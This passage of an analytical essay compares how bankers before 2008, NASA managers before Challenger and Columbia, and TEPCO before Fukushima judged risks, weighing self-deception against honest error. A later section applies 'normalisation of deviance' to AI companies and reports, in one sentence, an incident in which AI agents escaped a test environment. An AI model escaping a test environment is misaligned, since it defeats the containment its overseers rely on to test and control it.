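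Cheng and colleagues chose these managers because they priced the securities and because most of the scornful e-mails that emerged in lawsuits came from people at their level. These are good reasons, but the managers did not run the banks, and the study provides no direct evidence of what chief executives believed.

The study's average is also consistent with a minority of managers having foreseen the crash. If a tenth had foreseen it and bought nothing in 2005, the others would only have had to buy at a rate of 13.4 per 100 to produce the observed 12.1.

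A banker may know that particular loans are bad without expecting house prices to fall across the country. Cheng and colleagues accept this, since the managers they studied were not subprime borrowers and did not buy the same kind of homes. In Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng says bankers may have known about problems with subprime securities and still missed the wider collapse. The study therefore does not rule out that some bankers sold loans they knew were defective.

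### What top executives gained and lost

Two studies of executives' pay seem to contradict each other. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) examined the five highest-paid executives at each of two failed investment banks. Between 2000 and 2008, they took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman in cash bonuses and share sales, more than their shareholdings had been worth at the start of that period. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that bank chief executives in general did not cut their shareholdings before the crisis. They lost more than $30 million each on average, although the median loss was a little over $5 million.

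Both findings can be true of the same person. Suppose an executive owns shares worth $100 million in 2000. Over the next seven years she collects $150 million from bonuses and share sales, and in early 2007 she still has shares worth $200 million, which then become worthless. She ends up $50 million ahead, so her pay may well have encouraged her to take risks with other people's money. But if she had known what was coming, she could have sold the remaining shares and kept another $200 million.

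Share sales spread over eight years are weak evidence of whether an executive foresaw 2008, because people also sell to diversify or to spend the money. A sudden rise in sales in 2006 would be much more suspicious. Bank chiefs' losses on the shares they kept suggest that most did not expect their own banks to fail. The losses do not show that the chiefs had thought carefully about the possibility, since someone who had already made a fortune could be careless with the remaining shares and still be rich.

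Other insiders also lost heavily. In June 2007 two hedge funds run by Bear Stearns reported enormous losses on subprime securities. Foote and colleagues note that the firm's executives were major investors in the funds. By June 2008 Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on subprime mortgages and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. Both had owned companies that made such loans.

Some buyers of the securities, however, were investing other people's money. Calomiris (2008) argues that a conflict of interest between asset managers and their clients best explains the unwise investments. A fund manager can earn fees from a purchase that he privately thinks is foolish. The investors in the housing study did about as well in their own home trades as the analysts and lawyers did, which suggests that they did not secretly know better. But this is only indirect evidence about what they thought of the securities.

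### Lehman's five scenarios

Bankers' own analysts had worked out what a fall in house prices would do to their securities. For *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2009), Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues read what five large banks wrote about mortgages between 2004 and 2006. One report, from August 2005, gave five forecasts for house prices, with the probability of each and the share of a typical pool of new subprime loans that investors would lose in each case. Gerardi and colleagues called its publisher "Bank B", but Foote and colleagues later identified it as Lehman.

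| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

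Over the next three years, prices did slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario. By 2012, analysts expected losses of about 22% on comparable loans. Lehman's analysts had therefore judged the consequences of a fall quite well, but they had wrongly thought a fall was unlikely.

Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of 6.0%. To see how much depends on the last row, let p be the probability of a meltdown and keep the other four scenarios in the same proportions to one another. Their average loss is 5.43%, so

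expected loss = 5.43% × (1 − p) + 17.1% × p

Raising p from 5% to 20% increases the expected loss from 6.0% to only 7.8%. Someone who owned the whole pool could badly misjudge the risk of a meltdown and still be roughly right about the average loss.

Investors in a single tranche had no such margin. For example, a tranche that bears the losses between 12% and 17% of the pool loses nothing in the first four scenarios and everything in a meltdown, so its expected loss is p, the probability of a meltdown.

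| Probability of a meltdown | Expected loss on the whole pool | Expected loss on the tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0% | 5% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 10% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 20% |
| 40% | 10.1% | 40% |

If house prices fall everywhere, all 100 tranches in a CDO made of 100 such tranches fail at once, even though the CDO looks diversified because its loans come from 100 different pools. This is roughly what happened to the securities that banks created in 2006. According to Foote and colleagues, investors lost money on less than 10% of the top-rated tranches of ordinary mortgage pools, but on about 90% of the top-rated tranches of CDOs built from those pools.

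It was unclear in 2005 whether Lehman's 5% probability of a meltdown was reasonable. Analysts at another bank pointed out that annual national house prices had not fallen since at least 1972, but a third bank objected that prices had often fallen after allowing for inflation. Economists were also divided, and Gerardi and colleagues conclude that a person could genuinely believe that prices would not fall substantially. Lehman's forecasts, however, heavily favored growth. Its base scenario had prices rising by 5% a year, and it gave a 30% chance to growth of 8% or more. From 1890 to 2004, prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation. Lehman's tables implied widespread losses in a meltdown, but according to Gerardi and colleagues its analysts did not discuss these losses.

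The rating agency Standard & Poor's, by contrast, took the possibility of a severe fall in house prices seriously but underestimated the damage it would do. In September 2005 it tested a fall of 30% on the coasts and 10% inland, and predicted that subprime pools would lose 5.8%. Analysts at one of the banks replied that this was less than half their own estimate for the same scenario. They were also optimistic about subprime securities, but because they thought such a fall was very unlikely.

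### Self-deception or honest error

The housing study is good evidence against full awareness of the crash because managers who expected it would have made fewer purchases. Suppose that managers who foresaw the crash would have made 3 purchases a year per 100 homeowners, and managers who did not would have made 12. The actual rate in 2005 was 12.1, far closer to what we would expect from managers who did not foresee the crash.

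Like other personal stakes, a home purchase shows that the buyer is sincere, but it doesn't show how he formed his belief. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests "do not distinguish between specific reasons for unawareness".

Some differences among the managers hint at motivated reasoning. Those who worked for issuers had more reason to want the boom to continue, and they did worse with their own homes. Managers at firms whose shares later fell furthest also did worse, as one might expect if denial spreads within a company as Bénabou's model describes. But optimists may have been more likely to take those jobs, and people in Southern California had seen prices rise faster than almost anyone else had, which could have led them to expect further rises in good faith.

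Bank analysts had data on how borrowers behaved when house prices rose a little and when they rose a lot, and they estimated the effect of a fall fairly accurately. But they had hardly any recent experience of a national fall, and they were very optimistic that one would not happen. Kunda would expect wishes to have the most influence where there is so little evidence, but honest forecasters also make their worst mistakes there. Gerardi and colleagues add that an analyst could have kept a comfortable outlook by choosing whichever statistical model predicted the fewest defaults, though they do not show that anyone did so deliberately.

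Analysts at JPMorgan were slow to give up hope once house prices began to fall. Between December 2006 and March 2007, the titles of four consecutive monthly updates referred to signs of stabilisation. In September they said prices were near the bottom, and in November the title began with "UGLY!" Someone who badly wanted the decline to end might read the data this way, but so might a forecaster who kept expecting prices to return to their usual growth. The bank also sold mortgage securities, so the analysts may have been less hopeful in private.

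Paulson, who had never traded mortgages, reached the opposite conclusion from public data. He and a colleague found that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their long-run trend. He had no career in mortgages to protect, which may have helped him see this. But many outsiders make bold bets, and the ones who lose rarely become famous.

Timing would be a better test, as it is in laboratory experiments. Researchers could follow people who moved into mortgage securities from other jobs and see whether they became more eager to buy homes after the move, compared with colleagues in the same city who stayed. A jump soon after the move would suggest the new job had changed their beliefs, although they might also have picked up honest but mistaken opinions from their new colleagues. Cheng and colleagues collected many of the managers' career histories, so part of the data exists.

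### Richard Bowen's warnings at Citigroup

Richard Bowen was a chief underwriter in Citigroup's consumer lending business, where he supervised 220 people who checked mortgages that the bank bought from other lenders, mostly to resell. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that in June 2006 he discovered that about 60% of these loans were defective, meaning they broke Citigroup's own rules or lacked required documents. Citigroup had promised buyers that the loans met its standards, so buyers could demand that it buy back the defective ones. Bowen said he repeatedly warned managers in e-mails, reports and meetings, but the bank kept buying the loans, and in 2007 the defective share rose above 80%.

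On 3 November 2007 Bowen bypassed his managers and sent an urgent e-mail to Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who chaired the executive committee of Citigroup's board, and to the bank's finance, risk and audit chiefs. The next day Citigroup announced it expected to write off a further $8 billion to $11 billion on subprime investments, and its chief executive, Charles Prince, resigned. Rubin told the Commission that he or somebody else had passed the e-mail to the right people and that they had acted promptly. Citigroup said it had investigated Bowen's claims and revised its system of reviews. Bowen said that after his warnings he went from supervising 220 people to two, and that his bonus and performance rating were cut.

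Much of this is Bowen's own account, and he had a grievance against his employer. The term "defective" covers loans with a missing document as well as loans to borrowers who could never repay. But if Bowen is right, his superiors heard the warning many times, and about 17 months passed before he took it to the bank's leaders. It is unclear how much Rubin or Prince had heard by then. If they had heard nothing, their confidence in the bank's loans may have been sincere, even though managers several levels below them had good reason to doubt the loans.

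Prince might not have reacted even to an accurate report about the bank's other great danger, its holdings of top-rated CDO tranches. He told the Commission that news of $40 billion of triple-A paper, on a balance sheet of $2 trillion, would not have excited his attention. He also said it would not have been useful for someone to warn him of a one-in-a-billion chance that it would go wrong. The real chance was about the same as that of a nationwide fall in house prices, which Lehman's analysts had put at one in twenty. Chief executives saw the risk summarized as a credit rating, which did not show that it depended on house prices.

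## NASA's risk estimates for the Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates from within the space agency NASA of the chance of such a loss in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the presidential commission that investigated the accident. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Unlike Lehman's analysts, who had to guess the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices that hardly any of them had seen, NASA's managers employed people who knew the shuttle intimately, yet their estimate was a thousand times lower than the engineers'.

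### Where the two figures came from

The engineers' estimate was close to the record of earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, a safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle needed explosive charges that ground controllers could use to destroy it if it fell towards a city. The shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, and 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design and that great care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

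In a lecture the following year, Feynman (1987) described a small test at NASA's Marshall centre, which was responsible for the shuttle's engines and boosters. He asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that the main engines would make a flight fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, who had just assured Feynman that there was no disagreement about the engines, wrote that nobody could quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, which visibly astonished his engineers. He then lowered this to slightly less than 100%, and finally put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, 500 times lower than the engineers' estimate.

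Engineers also disagreed about the chance of engine failure. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, while Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300 and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's engineers may have known the engines best, or they may have wanted to think well of their own product.

Feynman suggested two reasons for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, which would be knowing deception. Or they may have believed the figure, which would mean they were barely communicating with their engineers. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that NASA assured Americans in 1981 that the shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747.

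### What the risk turned out to be

The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two crews, about one for every 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two crews would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million.

NASA later used what it had learned in 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk of the early ones. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a newspaper report on the same work, which put the risk at 1 in 10 for Challenger's last flight and the 15 before it. Hamlin (2011) explains in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk barely fell over the first 25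 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell mostly after disasters, and sometimes it rose. The overall risk went up by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the fuel tank, because more debris then hit the shuttle.

John Shannon, the shuttle programme's manager in 2011, said of the true risk that "there was no way to know at the time". He was partly right. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before Challenger's last flight, about 1 in 10, was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown then, which puts the best available estimate at about 1 in 50. Honest ignorance can therefore explain an underestimate by a factor of five. But the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of about 10,000, which leaves a factor of about 2,000 to explain. The engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was much closer, at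 about half the best available estimate.

| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers, before Challenger | about 1 in 100 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | about 1 in 35 |
| Recalculation for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Recalculation for the last flights | 1 in 90 |
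| Actual losses, all flights | 1 in 68 |

Weatherwax came fairly close three years before the accident by relying more on failure data. The Wiggins figures came from "engineering judgment". Harry Jones describes what appears to be the same study in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The analysts had found that solid-fuel boosters failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers complained that the study had gathered data and then disregarded it, "apparently per sponsor direction". Whoever substituted the lower rates must at least have seen the measured one. That looks more like deception than self-deception, although an official who believed that the old rockets were irrelevant could have done it in good faith.

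NASA's managers had some reason to distrust risk calculations. During the Apollo programme, an analysis had put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and ended the work. Six of the seven crews that then set out to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home. Jones thinks NASA drew the wrong lesson from this success, because fear of the danger had made Apollo's engineers careful. But a manager who had seen a forecast prove so wrong could sincerely have trusted his own judgement more. Because the administrator had ended the calculations, his successors also had fewer estimates to check their judgement against.

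### What 24 safe flights could prove

Before Challenger's last flight, shuttles had come home 24 times out of 24. To see how far this supported the managers, compare the chance of 24 safe flights on each side's estimate:

0.99999²⁴ ÷ 0.99²⁴ = 0.9998 ÷ 0.786 = 1.27

The record therefore favoured the managers' figure over the engineers' by only 1.27 to 1. Someone who initially thought the engineers nine times as likely to be right should still have thought them seven times as likely. NASA would have needed about 300 flights in a row without a loss for the record to favour the managers' figure by 20 to 1. At nine flights a year, the most it ever flew, that would have taken 33 years.

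A single loss is much more informative, because the engineers' estimate made it 1,000 times as likely as the managers' did. After Challenger, the whole record favoured the engineers' estimate by almost 800 to 1, but it could not show whether that estimate was too optimistic. Twenty-four safe flights followed by a loss are about equally likely at a risk of 1 in 10 and at 1 in 100, so the recalculated figures depend on knowledge of the hardware rather than a count of flights.

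The managers also counted some flights that came back damaged as plain successes. If a scorched seal were only twice as likely under the engineers' estimate of the risk as under the managers' estimate, one scorched seal would outweigh all 24 safe returns as evidence. Feynman compared the managers to someone playing Russian roulette who is reassured because the first shot did not go off.

### The seals

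Thiokol built the shuttle's boosters in sections. At each joint, two rubber rings called O-rings, a quarter of an inch thick and about 37 feet around, kept the hot gas in. Thiokol expected the pressure of the gas to squeeze the rings tight. But before the shuttle flew, Thiokol's engineers discovered that the pressure opened the joint slightly, so the rubber had to expand within a fraction of a second to fill the gap. They consulted the rubber's manufacturer, which, according to Feynman, told them that O-rings were not meant for this use and that it could give no advice.

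Thiokol tried small remedies, such as thin shims to tighten the joint, and the flights continued. On some flights, hot gas eroded an O-ring or blew past it. Before each launch, officials at NASA's flight readiness review considered the damage and accepted it. Feynman found a page of recommendations that described the lack of a good second seal as "most critical" but concluded further down that it was safe to keep flying.

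NASA officials claimed that the Shuttle's O-rings had a safety factor of three. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius, and in an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut to the depth of a full radius. Feynman objected that a safety factor is spare strength in a part that is working as designed, and the O-rings were not supposed to erode. If ordinary traffic cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because its beams were never supposed to crack. Officials also used a formula to predict the erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice as high as its curve.

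### The night before the launch

The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F, and the forecast for 28 January was below freezing. On the evening of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers told NASA managers in a teleconference that the shuttle should not fly below 53°F, because cold rubber springs back slowly. A manager at Marshall called the advice appalling, and NASA asked Thiokol to reconsider.

Thiokol's people left the call to confer. Its engineers still opposed the launch, but Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, changed his mind after someone told him to put on his "management hat". Feynman attributes the remark to somebody at Marshall, but according to testimony in the commission's main report, it came from Jerald Mason, a senior Thiokol executive. Thiokol then rejoined the call and recommended launching.

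Normally a contractor had to satisfy NASA that its equipment was ready to fly, but that evening the engineers had to show that it was not. Nobody had launched a shuttle in such cold, so nobody could prove that the seals would hold or that they would fail, and whichever side had to supply the proof was bound to lose the argument. Jones adds that NASA's procedures required quantitative data, not just an engineer's concern, to cancel a launch.

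The engineers had data on all the flights but mainly discussed those with damaged seals. Some of these had taken place in warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. When the commission later included the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been less than half a percent.

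Jesse Moore, the head of the shuttle programme at NASA headquarters, and the other senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument. Marshall's managers considered it settled. According to a later report by GAO, the US government's audit office, the commission criticised some managers' habit of trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of telling their superiors.

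Senior officials also said they had not known about the seal problem at all. This is harder to believe, because Feynman learned of it in a single day from engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, before the commission first met, and NASA headquarters had received a briefing on the seals in August 1985.

### Mistake or gamble

The commission concluded that managers had known the launch was risky and had bypassed safety procedures to stay on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected her own research to confirm this, because she had a theory that competition drives organisations to break rules. Jones recounts that she changed her mind after studying the records. Most of the actions that outsiders took for rule-breaking were exceptions that officials had approved after a formal assessment. In her 1996 book on the launch decision, Vaughan attributes the disaster to mistakes rather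 than misconduct.

Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which NASA's engineers came to accept damage to the shuttle. Engineers find a departure from the design, such as a scorched O-ring, study it, find a reason to accept it, and properly record the decision. When the shuttle comes back safely, the damage they accepted becomes the standard for judging the next flight. After several rounds, a group may accept damage that its members would have found unacceptable at the start, without anyone having made a reckless choice.

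Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, explains why people higher up did not intervene. An organisation's division of labour and reporting lines can obscure what information means even when nobody conceals it. A senior official who sees the seals as one approved item in a long list cannot easily tell that the damage is getting worse.

Her account fits Marshall's managers fairly well. Another day's delay would embarrass them, but losing a crew on live television would end careers, so even a selfish manager would have been foolish to launch if he thought the danger was serious. The managers also defended their reasoning after the accident, although people whose reputations are at stake tend to do that whatever they believed at the time.

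Lund's case is harder to interpret. He changed his recommendation after being reminded of his role, although nobody had given him new data about how the rubber behaved in the cold. That timing suggests motivated reasoning, but he may still have believed his engineers and given the customer what it wanted.

Normalisation explains the 1 in 100,000 estimate less well, because people can get used to scorched rubber gradually, but replacing a measured failure rate with an invented one is a single decision. Feynman's theory was that NASA had exaggerated how cheaply and how often the shuttle would fly to win Congress over, and that its senior officials then preferred not to hear about difficulties so that they could be more "honest" when they asked for money. An official who avoids bad news for this reason is not quite lying or deceiving himself, since he must suspect what he would hear. Feynman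 admitted that many people had explained to him why the theory was wrong, and that he could not remember their explanations.

### Columbia and the foam

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas on re-entry. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights. Like the scorched rings, these strikes had become familiar, and managers treated them mainly as damage to repair between flights.

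This time engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch and had two weeks to assess it. They asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request because nobody had shown that the pictures were necessary, which the engineers could not do without the pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw this as the same reversal of the burden of proof that had occurred in 1986.

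Engineers from Boeing, a contractor, also estimated the damage and presented their results on slides. The board's report includes a critique of one slide by Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information. The slide's title said that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the model tended to overstate how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's tiles. The caveat that the real strike was far outside the range of the tests appeared in the last lines, in smaller type. The foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with about 3 for the test pieces. A hurried reader would have concluded that the estimate was cautious, although it had almost no basis. The engineers had hidden nothing. The managers in charge of the flight then heard an even shorter spoken version.

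The 1986 commission had called for independent oversight of safety. Seventeen years later, Jones notes, NASA's safety staff still depended for their funding on the programmes they checked. The board concluded that the two accidents had the same organisational causes and adopted Vaughan's explanation. Because she helped write the report, this is weaker confirmation than an independent finding would be.

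Jones thinks both inquiries put too much weight on culture. The shuttle carried its crew beside the rockets instead of above them, relied on fragile tiles and had no means of escape. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, 135 flights would produce 1.35 losses on average, so a much better-run agency flying the same machine might also have lost two crews. He is right that two losses need no special explanation. But NASA had repeated warnings of the faults that caused them, and acting on those warnings would probably have prevented these two accidents, if not others.

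### From the shuttle to AI companies

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They identify four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening independent oversight. They find false assurance and schedule pressure in the Challenger case and use two other disasters to illustrate the remaining mechanisms.

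In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. According to one account, operators had got used to dealing with small faults informally, without reporting them, so the people who could have recognised a pattern never saw one. When several faults occurred together, the operators could not work out what was happening inside the reactor.

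Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had gradually given the software more power over the aircraft and let it rely on one sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety work for the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The case is also another example of false assurance from past success. Kroll and colleagues note that Boeing cited the software's good record on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

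Barkett and colleagues see all four mechanisms in AI development. Companies race one another, and each model they release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next. Safety researchers may lack the authority to stop a release, and companies write and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

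The AI companies' self-regulation is easy to verify because they publish their policies. There is less evidence that the burden of proof has shifted, as it did at NASA. Barkett and colleagues support this claim with four works on competition in AI and cooperation between companies, three of them published before 2019. None is a record of how a company decided to release a model. The evidence about Challenger, by contrast, includes sworn testimony about who said what on the evening before the launch.

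Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that the analogy has limits. An inspector can measure how far gas has eaten into a rubber ring, while AI developers often cannot tell whether odd behaviour is a warning or normal. That could make drift easier, because there is no clear standard to depart from. But people who work on AI safety have discussed these dangers far more openly than NASA did before 1986. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help much if the organisation stays the same, though they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. NASA's experience after Challenger is some evidence for their reply, since the agency lost Columbia even though it had read a long public report on its own failings.

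### Counting only the disasters

Barkett and colleagues' three cases all ended in disaster, and they say that such cases cannot show how often drift ends that way. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 organisations with dangerous technologies drift, and that disasters strike 12 of these and 2 of the other 400. Drift would be present in 12 of the 14 disasters, but 98% of the organisations that drifted would not have a disaster. They would still be four times as likely to have one as the organisations that did not drift.

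Now suppose that 857 of the 1,000 drift, with the same 14 disasters. About 1.4% of each group has one, so drift makes no difference to the risk. The disasters are the same as before, so someone who ignored the uneventful cases couldn't tell the two situations apart. The people on the 1986 teleconference made a similar error when they concentrated on the flights with damaged seals.

Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalised deviance in every industry it covered, including oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They take this as a sign that the problem is general. The finding also implies that much normalised deviance never leads to a catastrophe, since catastrophes in these industries are rare.

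Feynman also examined the shuttle's main engines and flight software, neither of which had failed on Challenger, to find out whether the trouble with the boosters was general. He found similar trouble in the engines. NASA's original rule, which seemed to follow FAA practice, limited an engine to half the time that two sample engines had run without failing. The FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at that same time, with no margin. Later it argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. NASA had loosened its standard much as it had for the booster seals, but the engines never destroyed a shuttle, and engineers seem to have stopped the cracking by redesigning the blades.

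Feynman found no gradual lowering of standards in the Shuttle's software work. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found at that stage as serious. It had found only about six. The software staff faced the same pressure to launch as the rest of the agency, and managers had recently suggested cutting their tests to save money. Pressure therefore does not always lower standards. The independent testers may be the reason it did not do so here, though one example cannot establish that.

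Barkett and colleagues propose a test for AI companies that would not need a disaster. Researchers could go through every revision of the companies' safety policies and record whether the rules changed after new evidence about safety, which would suggest honest learning, or after a competitor's move, which would suggest normalisation. The two will often be hard to separate, because a rival's new model can be both a competitive move and a source of new evidence about safety.

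## The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water knocked out the power that cooled the reactors, and three melted down. Almost three years earlier, engineers at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had received an estimate that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences were based on a maximum of 5.7 metres. TEPCO's managers sent the estimate out for further study. Unlike NASA's managers, who had grown used to visible damage through normalisation of deviance, they had to judge a danger that nobody had seen at the site.

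### The forecast behind the number

In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a Japanese government body, published a forecast for the Japan Trench, which runs along the north-eastern coast. The Tokyo High Court reviewed it in a 2025 ruling on TEPCO's directors. The forecasters counted three large tsunami-raising earthquakes along the trench in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, none of them off Fukushima. They reasoned that the plates met in much the same way along the whole trench, so the next such earthquake could strike anywhere on it. If earthquakes arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

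1 − e^(−30 × 3/400) = 20%

For any one 200-kilometre stretch, such as the sea off Fukushima, the forecast gave about 6%.

The evidence for the forecast was thin. Nobody was sure where the 1611 earthquake had happened, and the panel's chairman worried that counting fewer earthquakes would lower the probability and weaken the warning. People who want to raise an alarm can also interpret evidence to suit their aim. In 2003 the headquarters graded its forecast C, on a scale from A to D, for both location and probability. Experts also disagreed. In a 2004 survey, six seismologists gave an average weight of 60% to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere on the trench, and 40% to the view that it would recur only where it had happened before.

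TEPCO relied on a different method, which the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published five months before the forecast. That method included no earthquake source on the stretch of the trench off Fukushima. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's 1966 design had assumed a water level of 3.1 metres, and TEPCO raised this to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres after applying the society's method.

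In 2006 the regulator told operators to recheck their plants against stricter guidelines. By December 2007 TEPCO's civil engineers had concluded that they would have to use the government forecast, because a seismologist who would review their work firmly supported it. A TEPCO subsidiary moved a model of the 1896 earthquake down the trench to the position worst for the plant, and in spring 2008 it reported an estimated tsunami height of 15.7 metres.

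### Who heard about it

On 10 June 2008 the engineers spent more than an hour and a half briefing Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. The estimate astonished him and the staff from other departments. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, so the wave would leave up to 5.7 metres of water there. Because water piles up against a wall, keeping it out would take a wall about 10 metres high on that ground, or one about 3 metres high behind a new offshore breakwater. The engineers told Muto that the forecast had no clear grounds but could not be ruled out scientifically, and that the plant would not pass its review without taking it into account. He asked for more detail, including which permits a breakwater would need.

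In July Muto decided not to start work on the defences. TEPCO would ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast, use the society's existing method for the recheck in the meantime, and build whatever the study showed was necessary. Muto told his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, in early August, according to the Supreme Court of Japan (2025). TEPCO's first public account, reported in *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), was vaguer. According to that account, Takekuro had heard "by June 2010" and the board had never discussed the result.

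The estimate reached more senior executives only in a vague form. In February 2009 the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and other senior executives met to discuss earthquake safety. A department head remarked that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres could come, and nobody asked who they were or why they thought so. The remark did not link the warning to a government forecast or to TEPCO's own calculation, much as the heater engineer's one-in-ten became "valve issue, under review". An executive who heard only this remark could sincerely have continued to believe the plant was safe, although he could easily have asked for details.

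Critics believe the top executives knew more. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *News Watch* says TEPCO's executive committee had already approved the measures that the defendants then delayed. A manager told prosecutors that executives had accepted a tsunami plan in February 2008, when the estimate was still "7.7 metres or more". The Tokyo High Court did not believe him, partly because the minutes recorded no discussion of tsunamis and partly because prosecutors were questioning him as a suspect, which gave him a motive to spread the blame.

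### What it would have cost to believe the forecast

The High Court's ruling gives the dimensions of the walls but not their cost, though it does describe the cost of closing the plant while TEPCO built them. Nuclear fuel cost 0.4 to 0.6 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.9 to 11.2 yen for fuel at conventional power stations, so replacing each billion kilowatt-hours would have added roughly 6 to 11 billion yen in fuel costs. TEPCO would also have had to close its other Fukushima plant, where the same calculation predicted flooding. Together the two plants supplied about 23% of the region's electricity demand.

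The value of a seawall depended mostly on how likely a tsunami was to flood the plant. A court later put TEPCO's losses from the accident at 13.3 trillion yen. Multiplying that figure by the chance of flooding over 30 years gives a rough estimate of what complete protection would have been worth to the company.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly chance of a wave above 10 metres | Expected loss over 30 years |
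|---|---|---|
| Study for TEPCO, 2004 | about 1 in 100,000 | 4 billion yen |
| Study that TEPCO received just after the accident | about 1 in 10,000 | 40 billion yen |
| Government forecast, if every such earthquake off Fukushima flooded the plant | about 1 in 500 | 800 billion yen |

The last row is an upper limit, because many earthquakes off Fukushima would have produced a lower wave. Nobody in 2008 knew what an accident would cost. But the spread shows that a manager who hoped to avoid building only had to doubt the forecast, not the engineering, and Kunda's account predicts that he would find those doubts persuasive. He also had honest grounds for doubt, because the papers for Muto's briefing included a chart, made with a method still under development, that put the frequency of a wave high enough to reach reactor 6 at once in 100,000 to a million years.

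### The regulator and the safety myth

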